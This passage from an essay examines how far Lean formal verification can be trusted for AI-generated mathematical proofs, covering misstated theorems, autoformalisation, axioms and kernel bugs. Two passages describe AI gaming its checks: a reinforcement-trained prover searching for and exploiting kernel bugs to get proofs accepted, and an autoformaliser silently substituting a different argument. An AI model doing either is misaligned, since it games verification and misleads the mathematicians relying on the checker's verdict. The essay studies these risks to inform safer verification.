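Unlike a Lean check, a written proof also offers an explanation. Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes the manuscripts in a later release as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

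Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montréal, raises a related doubt in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority and says he does not *know* they are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself. This is a fair point about what one person knows. But anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean check, and it works the same way for a beginner as for a famous professor, whereas few people can repeat an expert's reading of 940 pages. Someone who works through a long proof also still has to trust their own fallible reasoning.

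### Does the formal statement mean what was intended?

A checker guarantees that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, and the guarantee is only as useful as the statement. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false.

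Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement *weaker* is more dangerous. If someone excluded zero but accidentally wrote n ≥ 3 and n ≤ 4, Lean would accept a valid proof of a result that mathematicians have had for centuries. The theorem might still be named "FermatsLastTheorem", and the user could believe they had proved it for every exponent above 2 when they had proved it only for 3 and 4.

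The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines and uses a well-tested library, so its meaning is settled. But Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another open problem, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because the classification is a complete list, and a wrong definition of one group on the list would probably make the theorem false. But a weakened statement could also have a proof, so this evidence can't replace reading the definitions.

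A paper can also claim more than its Lean code proves. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean files does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that is topologically a four-dimensional sphere but has a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spaces. The Lean check does not cover those claims.

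Even when the formal theorem is right, its proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In the easier one, the theorem is already in Lean and the AI only has to find a proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the AI has to translate every definition and step faithfully. An AI working on the easier task may replace a faulty argument with a sound one without saying so, so a proof that Lean accepts does not show that the written argument was correct. Bastounis and colleagues report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof.

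They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem in a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems, which includes the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). This result rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts. Experts can still agree on what a particular two-line statement means, and the result doesn't affect the validity of a formal proof that Lean has accepted.

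The accuracy of autoformalisation depends on the task and has changed quickly, so a single percentage would be misleading. In May 2026, researchers at Meta released formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that turned out to be full of errors. By November, independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's much larger translations, as Quanta Magazine reports. But these texts had precise definitions, and people had strong reasons to examine the results.

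Ordinary reasoning is harder to translate. Zheng and colleagues' method was most accurate on simple sentences, but even there it used known answers to check its translations. If a translated problem led to a different answer from the known one, the method translated it again. Known answers are rarely available elsewhere. It is also unclear how to translate many everyday arguments faithfully. A lawyer might claim that a driver took "reasonable care", but that phrase has no agreed formal definition, and a checker can't supply one.

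### Axioms and kernel bugs

Every formal proof starts from some axioms. Lean's three standard ones are that equivalent statements count as equal, that an element can be chosen from any nonempty collection, and that items grouped together by a definition count as equal within the grouping. Mathematicians routinely rely on all three. Users can add other axioms, including false ones, and can use the keyword "sorry" to skip a proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains how to detect both with a single command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Any entry beyond the standard three means that the proof is incomplete or rests on a special assumption. For the Riemann proof, the command listed only the standard three.

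If Lean's axioms contradicted each other, Lean could prove any statement. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated a version of Lean's underlying logic into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. If that set theory is consistent, so is the logic. A theorem of Gödel's implies that nobody can prove the set theory consistent without assuming something at least as strong. But the same uncertainty applies to nearly all of mathematics, so it gives no special reason to distrust a machine's proof.

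Bugs in the kernel are a more practical concern. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with help from AI. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan found that the same trick could prove a contradiction. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. The logic was sound, but the program implemented it incorrectly. The Lean developers released a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

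The false proof also passed a second checker, a week-old version of nanoda. That version had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed, and the proof happened to exploit both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had copied the relevant part of its design from the official kernel and shared the kernel's bug. Using several independent checkers therefore protects against bugs in any one of them only if at least one checker rejects the false proof.

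Kernel bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs. A human mathematician is unlikely to trigger an obscure bug by accident. But an AI system that tries thousands of proofs to satisfy the kernel is in effect searching for anything the kernel will accept. On a false or very hard statement, exploiting a bug may be the easiest way to succeed. In the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that agents trained with reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut". A bug that affects one in a billion human-written proofs could therefore affect a large share of the proofs such a system submits.

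After the July incident, OpenAI used a model specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel, and it found several more programming mistakes. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda would have caught every one. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

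### Programs and physical machines

Formal proofs can also be about software. Such a proof can cover every input of a stated kind, which testing almost never can.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proofs about programs cannot guarantee what a computer will do. We can prove properties of a program as a mathematical object, but running it on a chip is a physical process, and we can learn how that process behaves only by observing it. A proof that a program adds correctly assumes that the machine carries out each instruction as the manual describes. The evidence for that assumption is inductive, and a design flaw, an overheated chip or a stray particle could make it false.

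Many computer scientists objected strongly at the time, partly because they had never claimed that proofs covered hardware. Researchers can also extend proofs from the program to the compiler that translates it for the machine, and then to the design of the chip. Each extension removes a possible source of error. But showing that the physical machine matches the design always requires empirical evidence.

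Proof checkers run on physical machines too, so Fetzer's argument applies to them. A flipped bit could in principle make a correct kernel accept an invalid proof. For this to have happened with the Riemann proof, the same fault would have had to affect different checkers on different computers. The remaining risk is therefore tiny, and it depends on hardware rather than on how often Claude's inferences are valid.
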